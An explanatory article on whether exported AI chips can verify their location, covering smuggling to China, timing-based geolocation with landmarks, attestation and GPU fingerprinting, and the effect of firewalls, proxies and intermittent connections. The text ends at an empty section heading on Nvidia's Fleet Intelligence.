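# Can AI chips report where they are? Firewalls, air-gapped data centers and the meaning of a missing signal

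## What is location verification for AI chips, and why is it wanted?

Location verification for AI chips means checking that an exported chip is still in the country or building its buyer declared. The United States restricts where the most powerful AI chips may go, but smugglers have moved large numbers of them to China, and the government cannot reliably track a chip once it leaves the seller. Since 2025, members of Congress, the White House and several research groups have explored using the chips themselves to verify their location. In the leading proposal, a server at a known place sends the chip a coded message, and the time the reply takes sets a maximum distance between them. A reply may not arrive if the chip is behind a firewall, on an isolated network or packed in a crate, where it may stay for months.

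### The chips and how they reach their users

An AI chip is a data center processor built to train or run AI models. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the American company Nvidia designs most of the ones at issue here. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) explains that the export rules cover specialized models such as Nvidia's H100 but not the GPUs in gaming computers. A GPU depends on the server it sits in, which also holds ordinary processors, memory and a network connection. Servers sit in racks in a data center, which supplies power and cooling. One of Nvidia's large systems can hold 72 GPUs and 36 other processors, and the Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons, according to Fortune. Any message to or from a GPU normally passes through its server and the building's network, so the people who run the building can influence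 whether it gets through.

Nvidia often has no direct dealings with the final user. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), customers buy from Nvidia itself, from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo, or through distributors and resellers. A few large distributors dominate distribution, but they rarely sell to end customers. They supply resellers, which are small firms scattered around the world. A chip can be diverted at any of these sales, and the seller may not know it. Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), described to Marketplace (2025) a server company that sells to a buyer who appears legitimate but is actually in China, after which "the server ends up in Hong Kong or in Shenzhen."

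The law gives sellers only limited reason to look further. Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what happens after a resale unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert the goods. Avellar and Grunewald add, however, that warning signs create a duty to ask and that a seller may not deliberately avoid finding out. Foreign resellers are liable too, but following the paperwork inside a foreign company usually requires a foreign government's cooperation.

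### Export controls and diversion

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs American export controls. In October 2022 the department restricted exports to China of all advanced chips with certain characteristics, and a year later it tightened and widened the rules, as Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) recounts. In April 2025 it added a license requirement for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, and lifted that restriction in July. Washington has since loosened policy further by deciding to let China buy the more powerful H200, which Tang and Tran discuss in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). Where a chip may lawfully be sent and how it may be used therefore depend on its model and the date.

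Diversion means moving an exported chip to a place or user for which the export was not authorized. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the researcher Erich Grunewald describes a common pattern that starts with a lawful import. A shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country takes delivery, someone relabels the chips and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000. In *Covert Compute*, a study for the research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) found 50 such shipments in trade records for 2023 to 2025. They passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia and were worth about $13.4 million in total.

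The two biggest known cases are far larger than those. In one, American prosecutors allege that Super Micro employees sent $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips to a front company, which was sending them on to China. The other involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. According to Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia counted equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. That leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for, though the counts don't show where they went.

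BIS has long looked for such cases through trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry, voluntary confessions and visits to foreign buyers. These methods do catch smugglers, but Avellar and Grunewald report that as of July 2026 the bureau was struggling to carry out even its existing checks, with a small budget and outdated technology. Location verification is appealing because it could run continuously and point inspectors to the places worth visiting. Feldgoise, interviewed about CSET's research in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), adds that having to spend money to get around the checks should deter some smugglers, though how many is "unknowable."

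### How many chips, and how sure is anyone?

Tavenner cites an estimate that over 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's model has a similar median of 466,000, with a 90% range of 211,000 to 1,086,000. Its median for smuggled computing power is equivalent to about 660,000 H100s, or roughly a third of China's total.

The range is wide mainly because no one knows what share of diversion has been noticed. Epoch AI's list of public allegations adds up to about 157,000 chips. Dividing by the share that investigators and journalists catch gives a true total near 200,000 if they catch 80%, about 630,000 if they catch 25%, and almost 1.6 million if they catch 10%. Epoch AI considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible and uses 25% as its central guess, partly by analogy with detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. It then lowers the totals to account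 for allegations that may be false and shipments that may never have arrived. This discount matters because allegations about Super Micro and Megaspeed account for about 130,000 of the 157,000 chips, and the model allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none.

Epoch AI also checked the result by estimating sales inside China, multiplying the number of gray-market vendors by the volume each might handle. The two estimates overlap, but this gives only some support, because the sales estimate takes its structure and several inputs from earlier work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a median of about 140,000. Customs records are better outside evidence. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server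 imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Customs records can differ for innocent reasons, but a gap of over $3 billion is hard to explain by bookkeeping alone.

The evidence therefore supports an estimate of "hundreds of thousands" fairly well, but offers little support for a more exact figure. It also leaves out chips that stay abroad and serve Chinese customers over the internet.

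### Nvidia's change of position

Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia CEO Sees No Evidence of AI Chip Diversion Into China* (2025) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in Taipei on May 17, 2025, that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion." He argued that the systems were too big to smuggle easily and that customers knew the rules and policed themselves. But size is a poor defense against diversion, because a company that has legally bought a two-ton rack can send it on as freight.

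When Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, its chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether Megaspeed or anyone else was smuggling chips. Huang replied that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to the partial transcript in *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026). He blamed the length of the supply chain. Nvidia sells to computer makers, who sell to data centers and clouds, and he said there were "sources of leakages" along the path.

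Huang admitted less than the headlines suggested. In the written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them, and that it was still investigating Megaspeed. When Senator Elizabeth Warren raised the earlier denials, he answered, "It was not a lie." Yet Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, within weeks of the Taipei interview, after inspecting Megaspeed's data centers. Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, quotes Huang's explanation that "they did not want us to look at some of the boxes." Nvidia had sent people to the buildings and counted the equipment, but eighteen months later Huang still could not tell the Senate whether chips had gone to China.

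Nvidia has begun using its own location checks. On November 30, 2026, it said it would require neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The software verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products for BIS audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

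### Ways of checking where a chip is

CSET's researchers sorted the available methods into five families. An inspector can visit the building. The owner can mail in chips for examination, usually a sample chosen at short notice. A video inspection shows the racks to someone elsewhere. Inventory tools keep a running record of which chips an owner has and where. Geolocation works out a chip's position from satellite signals such as GPS, from the networks it connects to (its network topology), or from how long it takes to reply to known servers.

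Satellite positioning is poorly suited to data centers. The signals are weak and often don't get through the walls, and a smuggler can broadcast false ones to make a receiver report the wrong place. Timing gives a much coarser position, but *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argued that it would be hard to falsify and still precise enough for export controls, which mostly depend on which country a chip is in. CSET asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In Tavenner's interview, Feldgoise says that only physical inspection and timing currently meet all four criteria, and that the others are not secure enough.

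The timing method is called delay-based or ping-based location verification. The trusted server at a known location is called a landmark, and the time between sending a challenge and receiving the reply is the round-trip time. Timing alone would not show which chip replied, so the chip also provides an attestation. This is a statement, signed with a secret key stored in the chip, that proves the chip's identity and the state of its firmware (its built-in software). A program called the host agent runs on the server that holds the chip and carries messages to and from it.

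All of this requires a network connection. A firewalled site has one but lets through only the traffic its operators permit. An air-gapped site is deliberately built with no network link to the outside. Chips may also be offline because they are in transit, in storage, under repair or retired, and a chip is "declared offline" if its owner reports this in advance. A chip is "silent" if an expected reply has not arrived, whatever the reason. The definition leaves the cause open because a missing reply at a landmark doesn't show whether the chip was smuggled or its server is switched off.

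### Three meanings of "feasible"

Congress has taken up these ideas in several bills. The main one, the Chip Security Act, would require location verification for controlled chips. Much of the argument over it has been about whether location verification is feasible, but people on both sides use "feasible" to mean different things.

One claim is that the technique works, meaning that a real chip can sign a reply and the timing can rule out distant places. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, recalls Nvidia's technical staff saying in private, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing a report in *MIT Technology Review*, notes that, according to Foster, Nvidia never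 put this in writing, and that the company did not respond to requests to confirm it. Still, "untested" was too strong, because Transformer mentions a successful demonstration with H100 chips.

Showing that the method works on a cooperative, well-connected server does little to show that it works at most of the sites where the chips are. A critic in Tech Policy Press called real-time tracking "not feasible at scale," citing chips buried in "opaque or multilayered" infrastructure. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says timing can be deployed at scale, but it proposes on-site audits for air-gapped data centers, so the two sides disagree less about such sites than it first appears. Avellar and Grunewald rate the delay-based method as highly effective but concede that it offers little visibility while chips are being shipped or stored in warehouses.

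The most demanding claim is that the results support enforcement, meaning BIS could reasonably open an investigation, send an inspector or refuse a license because of them. Even a correct location may not be enough for that. The Tech Policy Press critic points out that a GPU in Singapore might be serving an American company or a group controlled from China, and its location would be the same either way. A missing reply is even harder to act on, because its value as evidence depends on how often chips that never left their racks also fail to reply.

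## What does a timed reply prove about where a chip is?

A valid reply shows which chip's secret key signed it and the maximum distance it could have traveled. It doesn't prove that a particular GPU is in a particular building, but a limit of a few hundred kilometers is often enough to show that the chip isn't in China.

### One exchange, step by step

Suppose a landmark in Singapore checks a GPU whose owner has declared that it is in Johor, the Malaysian state just across the strait. The landmark generates a random number, notes the time and sends the number to the server that holds the GPU. The host agent on that server passes the number to the GPU, which signs it with its secret key. The host agent sends the signature back, and the landmark records when it arrives. The landmark then checks the signature against the certificate the manufacturer issued for that chip. Finally, it looks the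 chip up in a register of owners and declared sites, and checks whether the declared site is within the distance the timing allows.

The number must be random, or an owner could store one good answer, ship the GPU to China and keep sending the stored answer from Johor. Both time readings come from the landmark's clock, so a wrong or doctored clock in the data center doesn't affect the result. The result would mean little without the register, because a reply from near Singapore is reassuring for a chip declared in Johor but alarming for one declared in Frankfurt.

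In a plan for putting its 2024 proposal into practice, IAPS adds that the server may only pass on messages that the GPU has signed, and that it must not be able to copy the GPU's key. The landmark also has to time the signed message itself. The server's own software answers a plain ping, a short message used to test whether a machine responds. Timing plain pings and checking the signature separately would therefore show roughly where the server is and which GPU signed, but not that the two are in the same place.

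### From time to distance

During the round trip the signal has to cover the distance twice, and it can't outrun light. So:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light covers about 300 km per millisecond (ms) in a vacuum and about 200 km in glass fiber. Each millisecond of round-trip time therefore allows a distance of about 150 km at vacuum speed, or 100 km if the signal went through fiber. For the landmark in Singapore, with Shenzhen about 2,600 km away, that gives:

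| Round-trip time | Greatest distance in fiber | Greatest distance at vacuum speed | Could the chip be in Shenzhen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km | No |
| 3 ms | 300 km | 450 km | No |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km | Only if the signal beat the speed of fiber |
| 40 ms | 4,000 km | 6,000 km | Yes |

A 3 ms reply fits the declared site in Johor and rules out Shenzhen, because a reply from Shenzhen would take at least 26 ms through fiber and more than 17 ms by any route. A 40 ms reply fits both places, because the chip may be in Shenzhen or in Johor on a slow connection.

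Hainan, China's southernmost province, is closer to Singapore than Shenzhen is, though, at about 2,000 km. To rule out all of China, even for a signal travelling at the speed of light in a vacuum, a landmark in Singapore must receive the reply within about 13 ms. A GPU in Johor can easily meet that limit, because the signal takes less than a millisecond to make the journey, which leaves some 12 ms for signing, detours and queues. Seoul, however, is only about 40 km from North Korea, so a landmark there would have to receive the complete reply within roughly a quarter of a millisecond to rule out the other side of the border. How well timing works thus depends heavily on how far the landmark is from the nearest forbidden place.

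The limit based on the speed of light in a vacuum holds for any technology, while the fiber figure assumes that nobody has built a faster link, for instance by radio or laser. Brass and Aarne used the fiber figure in a hypothetical case in their 2024 IAPS study, with real travel times between data centers from a public source and the nearest landmark in Osaka. A chip in Tokyo had an average one-way time of 4.665 ms, which puts it within 933 km of Osaka and so outside China. If the buyer had resold the chip to a company in Shanghai, the one-way time would have been 24.24 ms. That allows a distance of up to 4,848 km, so they concluded that China "cannot be ruled out" and that someone should investigate.

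At vacuum speed, the correctly located chip fails too, because the same Tokyo reply then allows about 1,400 km, which reaches into northeastern China. After trying the vacuum limit on real ping times, Brass and Aarne thought that correctly located chips might fail it in more than half of cases. This was an impression from some experimenting, not a measured rate, and the Tokyo case involved no GPUs. The same problem appears in Microsoft's published figures for mid-2024, which give a round trip of about 10 ms between its two South Korean cloud regions, only some 300 km apart. Even at fiber speed, 10 ms allows 1,000 km, and both Beijing and Shanghai are within 1,000 km of Seoul. A landmark in Seoul that relied on this connection could not confirm that a chip in South Korea was outside China.

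### Why a slow reply settles nothing

A fast reply proves that a chip is near, because the signal cannot beat its minimum travel time, but a slow reply does not prove that the chip is far away, because many things besides distance can add delay. In an extreme example from IAPS, the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 ms, slightly longer than the roughly 349 ms between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so once a reply takes more than 200 ms, even the fiber limit cannot rule out any location.

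An owner can also slow replies down on purpose. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) calls round-trip time "one-sided evidence" for this reason. Added delay doesn't help a smuggler show that a chip is in Johor, but it can keep a landmark elsewhere from showing that the chip is nearby. IAPS therefore proposed a fixed limit in milliseconds. A reply that takes longer, whatever the cause, does not establish that the chip is outside a restricted country.

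This makes a slow reply ambiguous in much the same way as silence. It does show that the key that signed it was powered up and connected a moment ago, so an owner can hardly claim that the chip was sitting in a crate. But an investigator who gets a 40 ms reply from a chip supposedly in Johor knows little more about which country the chip is in than one who gets no reply.

A chip's past reply times can help a little. If a GPU has answered in about 3 ms for a year and then starts to take 30 ms, it may have been moved, but a new internet provider or a cable fault would also explain the change. IAPS suggested treating such jumps as a reason to investigate further, and they justify little more than that.

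### What widens the limit

The landmark measures only the total of the signal's travel time, the time the server and GPU take to process and sign the challenge, and any time the message spends in queues. The formula treats this total as travel time, so each millisecond of signing or waiting adds 100 km to the fiber limit, even if the chip is nearby.

The route also adds delay, because internet traffic follows the commercial arrangements between network companies and often goes far out of its way. In one IAPS example, a message from Moscow to New York went through St. Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, and covered 11,050 km instead of about 7,500. In countries with less developed networks, a provider may send even domestic traffic abroad and back. Large private networks can also add delay, so under the IAPS plan, landmarks would ideally have direct connections to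 the internet providers that the chips' owners use.

Congestion is the easiest of these problems to handle because it comes and goes. In the IAPS plan, each landmark takes about 20 measurements in a row and keeps the shortest, since that reply spent the least time waiting. The system then compares results over hours or days and flags a chip only if the suspicious readings persist. Repeating the measurements doesn't help with a permanent detour, which adds the same delay every time.

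The plan uses calibration to account for detours. Landmarks at known places ping one another, and the operators plot each delay against the true distance. They then fit a curve that gives a realistic maximum distance for each delay. If messages in a region always take a roundabout route, a delay of 10 ms might correspond to 500 km there instead of 1,000 km. This should clear many chips that are where they are supposed to be but would fail a limit based on physics alone.

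But a calibrated limit rests on measurements rather than a law of nature, so a chip can be farther away than it allows. The curve covers about 95% of the measurements, so roughly one pair of landmarks in twenty was farther apart than the limit. It also assumes that the chip's connection is no better than the ones used in the calibration. Subtracting a "normal" signing time or queue from the total adds another assumption. If the real delay was shorter than the operator assumed, the signal had time to go farther than the result suggests. Operators can choose a loose limit that is very hard to beat or a tight one that depends on assumptions about the owner's equipment, and the loose one is enough for Singapore and Johor.

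### How precise can the method get?

The H100 demonstration reported by Transformer shows that data center GPUs can take part in such an exchange. The size of the area where the chip could be, given the timing, depends on the network and the landmarks, and most of the evidence on this comes from locating ordinary computers.

Each reply puts the chip somewhere inside a circle around one landmark. If several landmarks get replies, the chip has to be inside all of their circles. For example, if two landmarks 400 km apart each get a reply in 3 ms, each circle is 600 km across, but the circles overlap in a lens-shaped area only 200 km wide and about 450 km long. A third landmark off to the side can shrink that area. A landmark on another continent usually doesn't narrow the area, because its circle is so large that it contains all the others.

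Alpay and Alpay's measurements on rented GPUs, from June 2026, show how much it matters that reference points are near the chip. In one run, with a machine declared to be in Sofia, they got usable times for 30 of 48 reference points. The smallest circle this gave for the chip's possible location had a radius of 3,168 km. The timing ruled out nine of the eleven false locations they tested, including Sydney and Tokyo, but not Reykjavik.

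Results were much better with RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices. For a server with a B200, one of Nvidia's recent data center GPUs, 169 of these devices returned times. The nearest measured 0.79 ms, which means the server was within 79 km of it, and the combined estimate was within 44 km of the declared data center. For a server with an older V100, the combined estimate from 167 devices was only within 270 km of the declared site. In that test, the nearest useful device could only show that the server was within 298 km of it.

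Both positions were good enough to exclude all eleven false locations, but each is a single case under favorable conditions. For the B200, the devices timed an open connection on the server and not a signature from the GPU, so the 0.79 ms includes no signing time. A landmark is also useful only if its operator knows where it is. One of the 169 devices had the wrong location on file, and the researchers had to discard it because it seemed to get a reply faster than light could have made the trip.

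Larger studies of ordinary computers suggest that an accuracy of about 100 km is a realistic aim in well-connected regions. The IAPS plan cites one that achieved this in Europe with 80 landmarks and another in the United States with 450. The European figure is the median distance between the best guess and the true location, so half of the estimates were worse. Such an error also doesn't set a firm limit on where a chip could be. If a best guess puts a chip 60 km inside Malaysia but may be off by 200 km, it is a poor basis for accusing or clearing anyone.

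Estimates of how many landmarks the world would need vary with the purpose. Brass and Aarne thought that several dozen at most would be enough to show that chips are outside restricted countries. Africa, Australia and the Americas would need only a few each because they are far from China and Russia, while parts of Asia and Eastern Europe might need one for each major city. AI Frontiers reports that fewer than 500 could give good accuracy worldwide. These estimates are compatible because showing that a chip in São Paulo is not in China takes far fewer landmarks than identifying which Brazilian city it is in.

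The figures in the current policy debate are more optimistic. The CAIS Action Fund says that timing can locate a chip to within about 50 miles (80 km). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), citing Tech Times, gives CSET's estimate as about 20 miles (32 km) at best. With a single landmark, 32 km would require a complete reply in about a third of a millisecond. Several landmarks could achieve the same precision with slower replies, but they would have to be close by and well placed. Precision of 20 miles is therefore realistic in a large city with good networks, but not for a data center hours from the nearest landmark.

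Even accuracy of 20 miles isn't enough to reliably tell neighboring data centers apart, so a chip will still pass if its owner moves it across town to an unauthorized customer. Parts of Johor are within 20 miles of Singapore, so the timing in the example can rule out China but fail to show which side of the strait the GPU is on. That may be harmless if the chip could lawfully go to either country, but not if the license names one site. Identifying the building would take a physical inspection, which CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) recommends alongside timing.

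### When a reply is false

A timed reply locates whatever holds the chip's secret key. If another device can sign with that key, it can answer promptly from the declared site while the GPU is somewhere else, and every check will succeed. The same can happen if someone takes over a landmark and falsifies its measurements.

Signatures of this kind, which Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software also relies on, are only as trustworthy as the protection of the keys. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) points out that Nvidia did not design that protection to withstand advanced attacks by people with physical access to the chip. Smugglers always have that access, but every chip has its own key, so a smuggler with 10,000 GPUs would have to repeat the attack 10,000 times unless a flaw exposed many keys together. The risk seems serious if a state is involved and much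 smaller if a shell company wants to resell a few racks quickly.

Landmarks are easier to protect because the people running the system choose where to put them and who looks after them, and can compare them with one another. In one experiment that Brass and Aarne describe, shifting a calculated position by about 700 km required control of a third of the landmarks. The IAPS plan uses a calculation that stays accurate even if a limited share of the landmarks report false times. CSET proposes having a third party certified by BIS run the landmarks and the servers that collect the results, because a chip company would have a conflict of interest.

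Brass and Aarne accepted that a determined state could probably defeat the system some of the time, but they still wanted to build it. They compared it to a spam filter, which people keep using although skilled senders get past it. The comparison is fair for deterrence, but a user can see the spam that gets through, whereas a chip whose false reply passes is registered as being in good order.

### Fingerprints in place of keys

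Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by tiny physical differences in its silicon. No two chips are manufactured exactly alike, and these differences affect how quickly their parts work. Unlike a secret key, which someone might copy, they are part of the chip itself.

The test has a GPU's many parallel processing units compete to read and increase one shared counter. The order in which they reach it varies from chip to chip, and over many rounds the results form a fingerprint. The landmark sends a number, called a seed, that sets the delays and determines which part of each unit is used, so every seed yields a different fingerprint. The seed serves as the random challenge. If a GPU had only one fingerprint, anyone who recorded it could send it again.

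Before selling a GPU, the manufacturer would run the program with many seeds and store each result as a fingerprint. Later, a landmark would send the GPU one of those seeds, time the answer and compare it with the fingerprint for that seed.

The researchers tried this on 24 rented H200 GPUs. They ran the program ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. Eight of every ten runs formed the stored record, and the other two were used for testing. Picking the closest match in the record identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time. When they ran the test twice and kept the better match, they were right every time, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%. Random guessing would have been right about 4% of the time, so software can measure real differences between GPUs of the same model.

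This result falls well short of a working check, partly because 24 GPUs is a small sample. The experiment also only matched each fingerprint to the GPU it most resembled among those 24. A landmark has to determine whether a fingerprint belongs to one particular GPU or to some other device, possibly one with no fingerprint on file. That requires a cut-off, and regulators need to know how often a wrong chip would pass. Tee and Happel don't report such a rate, and they note that fingerprints from the same GPU sometimes differed a good deal between runs.

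Timing is a harder problem. To estimate distance, the landmark has to subtract the 2.9 seconds of computing time, in which a signal could travel to the other side of the Earth and back more than ten times. If the computing time varies by 1%, the error is 29 ms, or 2,900 km in fiber, which is enough to make Singapore and Shenzhen indistinguishable. An owner who ran the program 1% faster could also keep the chip 2,900 km farther away without delaying the reply. Tee and Happel mention both problems but don't say how much the computing time varies. Until someone makes the program far shorter or its running time extremely regular, it can help identify a chip but does little to locate it.

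They also did not test whether a fingerprint survives shipping, restarts, changes of temperature or years of use. Alpay and Alpay provide some evidence of stability for a different quirk, how long each processing unit takes to reach the memory. On an RTX 5090, a gaming GPU, this pattern hardly changed over six hours at full load. But six hours is much shorter than a chip's life, and they told apart two GPUs that were different products, which is much easier than telling apart two H200s.

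Registration would take time as well. A GPU would need 260 stored fingerprints to use a new seed every week for five years. Running each seed eight times, as in the experiment, would take about 100 minutes of computing per chip before it leaves the factory. The hundreds of thousands of controlled GPUs already abroad have no stored fingerprints. Someone would have to confirm that each one is the chip its owner says it is, then register it where it is now.

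## Can a chip behind a firewall report its location?

A chip behind a firewall can report its location if the site's operators let the server make one outgoing connection. A firewall usually keeps outsiders from contacting the chip, but the server can connect to the landmark and receive the challenge over that connection. Every device along the way adds delay, which loosens the distance limit and can make a correctly located chip fail the check. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software already sends reports from GPUs over this kind of connection, though how it determines their location is much less clear.

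### The path from the landmark to the chip

When the landmark in Singapore sends a challenge to the GPU in Johor, it crosses the internet to the edge of the data center, where a firewall checks it against the rules for permitted traffic. Many companies also have a proxy or gateway, a machine that handles all traffic between the internal network and the outside. The host agent on the GPU's server then receives the challenge and gives it to the driver, the program the server uses to control the GPU. The driver passes it to the GPU over the server's internal wiring, and the signature returns by the same route.

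The GPU normally can't skip these steps, because it is a component of the server, like a disk drive, and has no internet address of its own. Large systems have fast links between GPUs, but those carry data among machines working on the same job and usually don't connect to anything outside the cluster.

Nvidia's *Architecture*, a page of the Fleet Intelligence manual, shows that several programs can sit on this path. Health data from a GPU passes through the driver, a software library and a separate management program before it reaches the agent. If the management program fails, the agent can still report on the server's processors and disks, but its GPU reports degrade, so a healthy GPU can disappear from the reports while its server is online.

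The owner controls everything on the path except the GPU's secret key, so they can always block or delay a reply but can't forge one as long as the key stays safe.

### Calling out instead of waiting for a call

Firewalls usually discard messages that nobody inside asked for, because attackers constantly scan the internet for machines that respond. Servers also often share a single public address, so a landmark can't address one of them directly. Even a ping sent out from a server may fail. Nvidia's *Troubleshooting* guide suggests pinging the Fleet Intelligence service to test a connection, but warns that a firewall may block the ping and gives a second test using HTTPS, the encrypted protocol that websites use. The second test requests a page that doesn't exist, and a quick "not found" error means the connection works.

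Firewalls commonly let servers open HTTPS connections to approved addresses and receive the replies. For a location check, the host agent would connect to the landmark and keep the connection open. The landmark could then send a random number over it at any moment and time the signed reply. It doesn't matter which side opened the connection, because the landmark starts timing only when it sends the number. Opening an encrypted connection takes several messages back and forth, so it has to be done before the timing starts.

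This is an ordinary way to manage servers. Intel's *Bare Metal Agents* describes management programs that always open the connection themselves, which Intel calls a "dial-out paradigm." Fleet Intelligence's agent also sends its data out over HTTPS, and Nvidia's *Configuration* page includes settings for routing that data through a company's proxy. At a site that already permits such traffic, a location check would need one more firewall rule to let these servers reach the landmarks.

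### What a proxy does to the distance limit

Suppose a proxy holds the challenge for 1 ms on its way in and the reply for 1 ms on its way out. The round trip grows by 2 ms, and the greatest possible distance in fiber grows by 200 km. If the GPU in Johor would otherwise reply in 3 ms, different proxies would have these effects:

| Delay added by the proxy | Total round trip | Greatest distance in fiber | Greatest distance at vacuum speed | Does the reply rule out all of China? |
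|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 ms | 300 km | 450 km | Yes |
| 2 ms | 5 ms | 500 km | 750 km | Yes |
| 8 ms | 11 ms | 1,100 km | 1,650 km | Yes |
| 15 ms | 18 ms | 1,800 km | 2,700 km | Only if the signal did not beat the speed of fiber |
| 30 ms | 33 ms | 3,300 km | 4,950 km | No |

This GPU can show that it is not in Hainan, the nearest part of China, only if the proxy adds no more than about 10 ms of delay, assuming signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, or 17 ms, assuming they travel at the speed of light in fiber. A proxy in the same building that only forwards encrypted data should stay within that limit. Decrypting and inspecting every message takes longer, and an overloaded proxy takes longer still, so operators would have to measure the delay at each site. Near Seoul, almost any proxy would add too much delay to rule out North Korea, because the border is so close.

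The proxy's location can matter more than its speed. Suppose a German company runs the Johor site and sends all its internet traffic through Frankfurt. The challenge travels from Singapore to Johor through Frankfurt, and the reply returns the same way, about 41,000 km in total. That takes more than 200 ms in fiber, which is too long to rule out any place on Earth, even though the GPU is near the landmark. To get a useful measurement, the company would have to let landmark traffic reach the internet from Johor instead of through Frankfurt.

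The delay a proxy adds, like any other delay, can't help a diverted chip pass unless the landmark's operator subtracts it. If the operator subtracts 10 ms for a slow proxy and the owner secretly installs one that takes 1 ms, the owner gains 9 ms, enough to make the chip appear 900 km closer to the landmark than it is.

### Why a gateway cannot answer for the chip

A gateway in Johor can answer a plain ping almost instantly and may acknowledge incoming data before the data reaches any server. A landmark that timed these responses would locate only the gateway.

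The gateway gives the GPU a Johor internet address, but it doesn't have the GPU's key, so it can't produce the signature. If the GPU is in Shenzhen, the gateway has to forward the challenge there, wait for the GPU to sign it and send the result back to Singapore. This takes at least 26 ms in fiber, just as it would without a gateway.

This works only if the landmark reveals the random number at the moment it starts its clock. If the gateway received the number an hour early, the GPU in Shenzhen could sign it, and the gateway could hold the signature and send it as soon as the clock started.

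Ordinary attestation is less strict about timing. It also uses a random number, often called a nonce, but a service that checks firmware can safely accept the signature seconds or minutes later. That is far too slow for checking location, because a reply that takes one second could have come from 100,000 km away through fiber, five times the greatest distance between any two places on Earth. A fresh attestation therefore doesn't locate a chip unless someone also times the reply to within milliseconds.

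### Links that work only part of the time

Some sites connect to the internet only at certain hours, perhaps because security staff open the link just for updates. A location check shows where a chip was at one moment, so the interval between checks determines how long a diverted chip can run before it misses one. With monthly checks, that is about two weeks on average and a month at most, which is less than 2% of the useful life of a chip that lasts five years.

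Weekly checks would reveal a problem sooner than monthly ones, but would also produce many more missed replies to investigate. Checking every hour gains little if an inspector needs six weeks to arrange a visit. An owner could in theory take chips to China and bring them back between monthly checks, but would lose days of computing time to shipping on each trip.

A short window can be enough for a large site. Suppose 10,000 GPUs share a link that opens for ten minutes a week, and each exchange takes 10 ms, including the signing. Twenty exchanges, the number in the IAPS plan, take a fifth of a second per GPU. Checking the GPUs one at a time would take 33 minutes, but checking five at a time would take less than seven. Checking them all at once would make the messages queue, and the delays would loosen the limit on how far away each GPU could be.

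A short window doesn't allow the check to be repeated over the following hours or days, which is how the IAPS plan distinguishes congestion from a real move. If the network is slow during those ten minutes, the next chance comes a week later, so it would make sense to agree on a spare window in advance.

The type of link also matters. A signal sent through a geostationary satellite travels about 36,000 km up and the same distance back down, and both the challenge and the reply make that trip. The exchange takes nearly half a second even with no other delays, so a site that depends on such a satellite can't prove its location by timing, however often it connects. Satellites in low orbit, a few hundred kilometers up, add far less delay.

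Storing replies to send later doesn't help show where the chip was. If the landmark sends a challenge and gets the signature an hour later, the formula allows a distance of 360 million km, more than twice the distance to the Sun. The signature still proves that the key was working at some time during that hour, which rules out a chip that was switched off in a crate the whole time.

A trustworthy clock inside the GPU could restore some of the lost information. The GPU would record when the challenge arrived and sign that time along with the random number, and the signed record could then wait for the next window. But this would time only the challenge's trip to the GPU, so each millisecond of clock error would shift the distance estimate by 200 km in fiber. An owner who could set the clock back by 13 ms could hide the whole distance between Singapore and Shenzhen. Relying on the landmark's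 clock alone avoids this risk but requires a live connection in both directions.

Checks of a chip's identity and firmware are less vulnerable to interruptions. Intel's documentation for its Trust Authority attestation service describes a local verifier that can check Nvidia GPUs without sending each attestation to Nvidia's cloud. The verifier still gets its reference values and certificate status from Nvidia, but checking locally makes it less dependent on Nvidia's service being available at the moment of the check.

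### How Fleet Intelligence works

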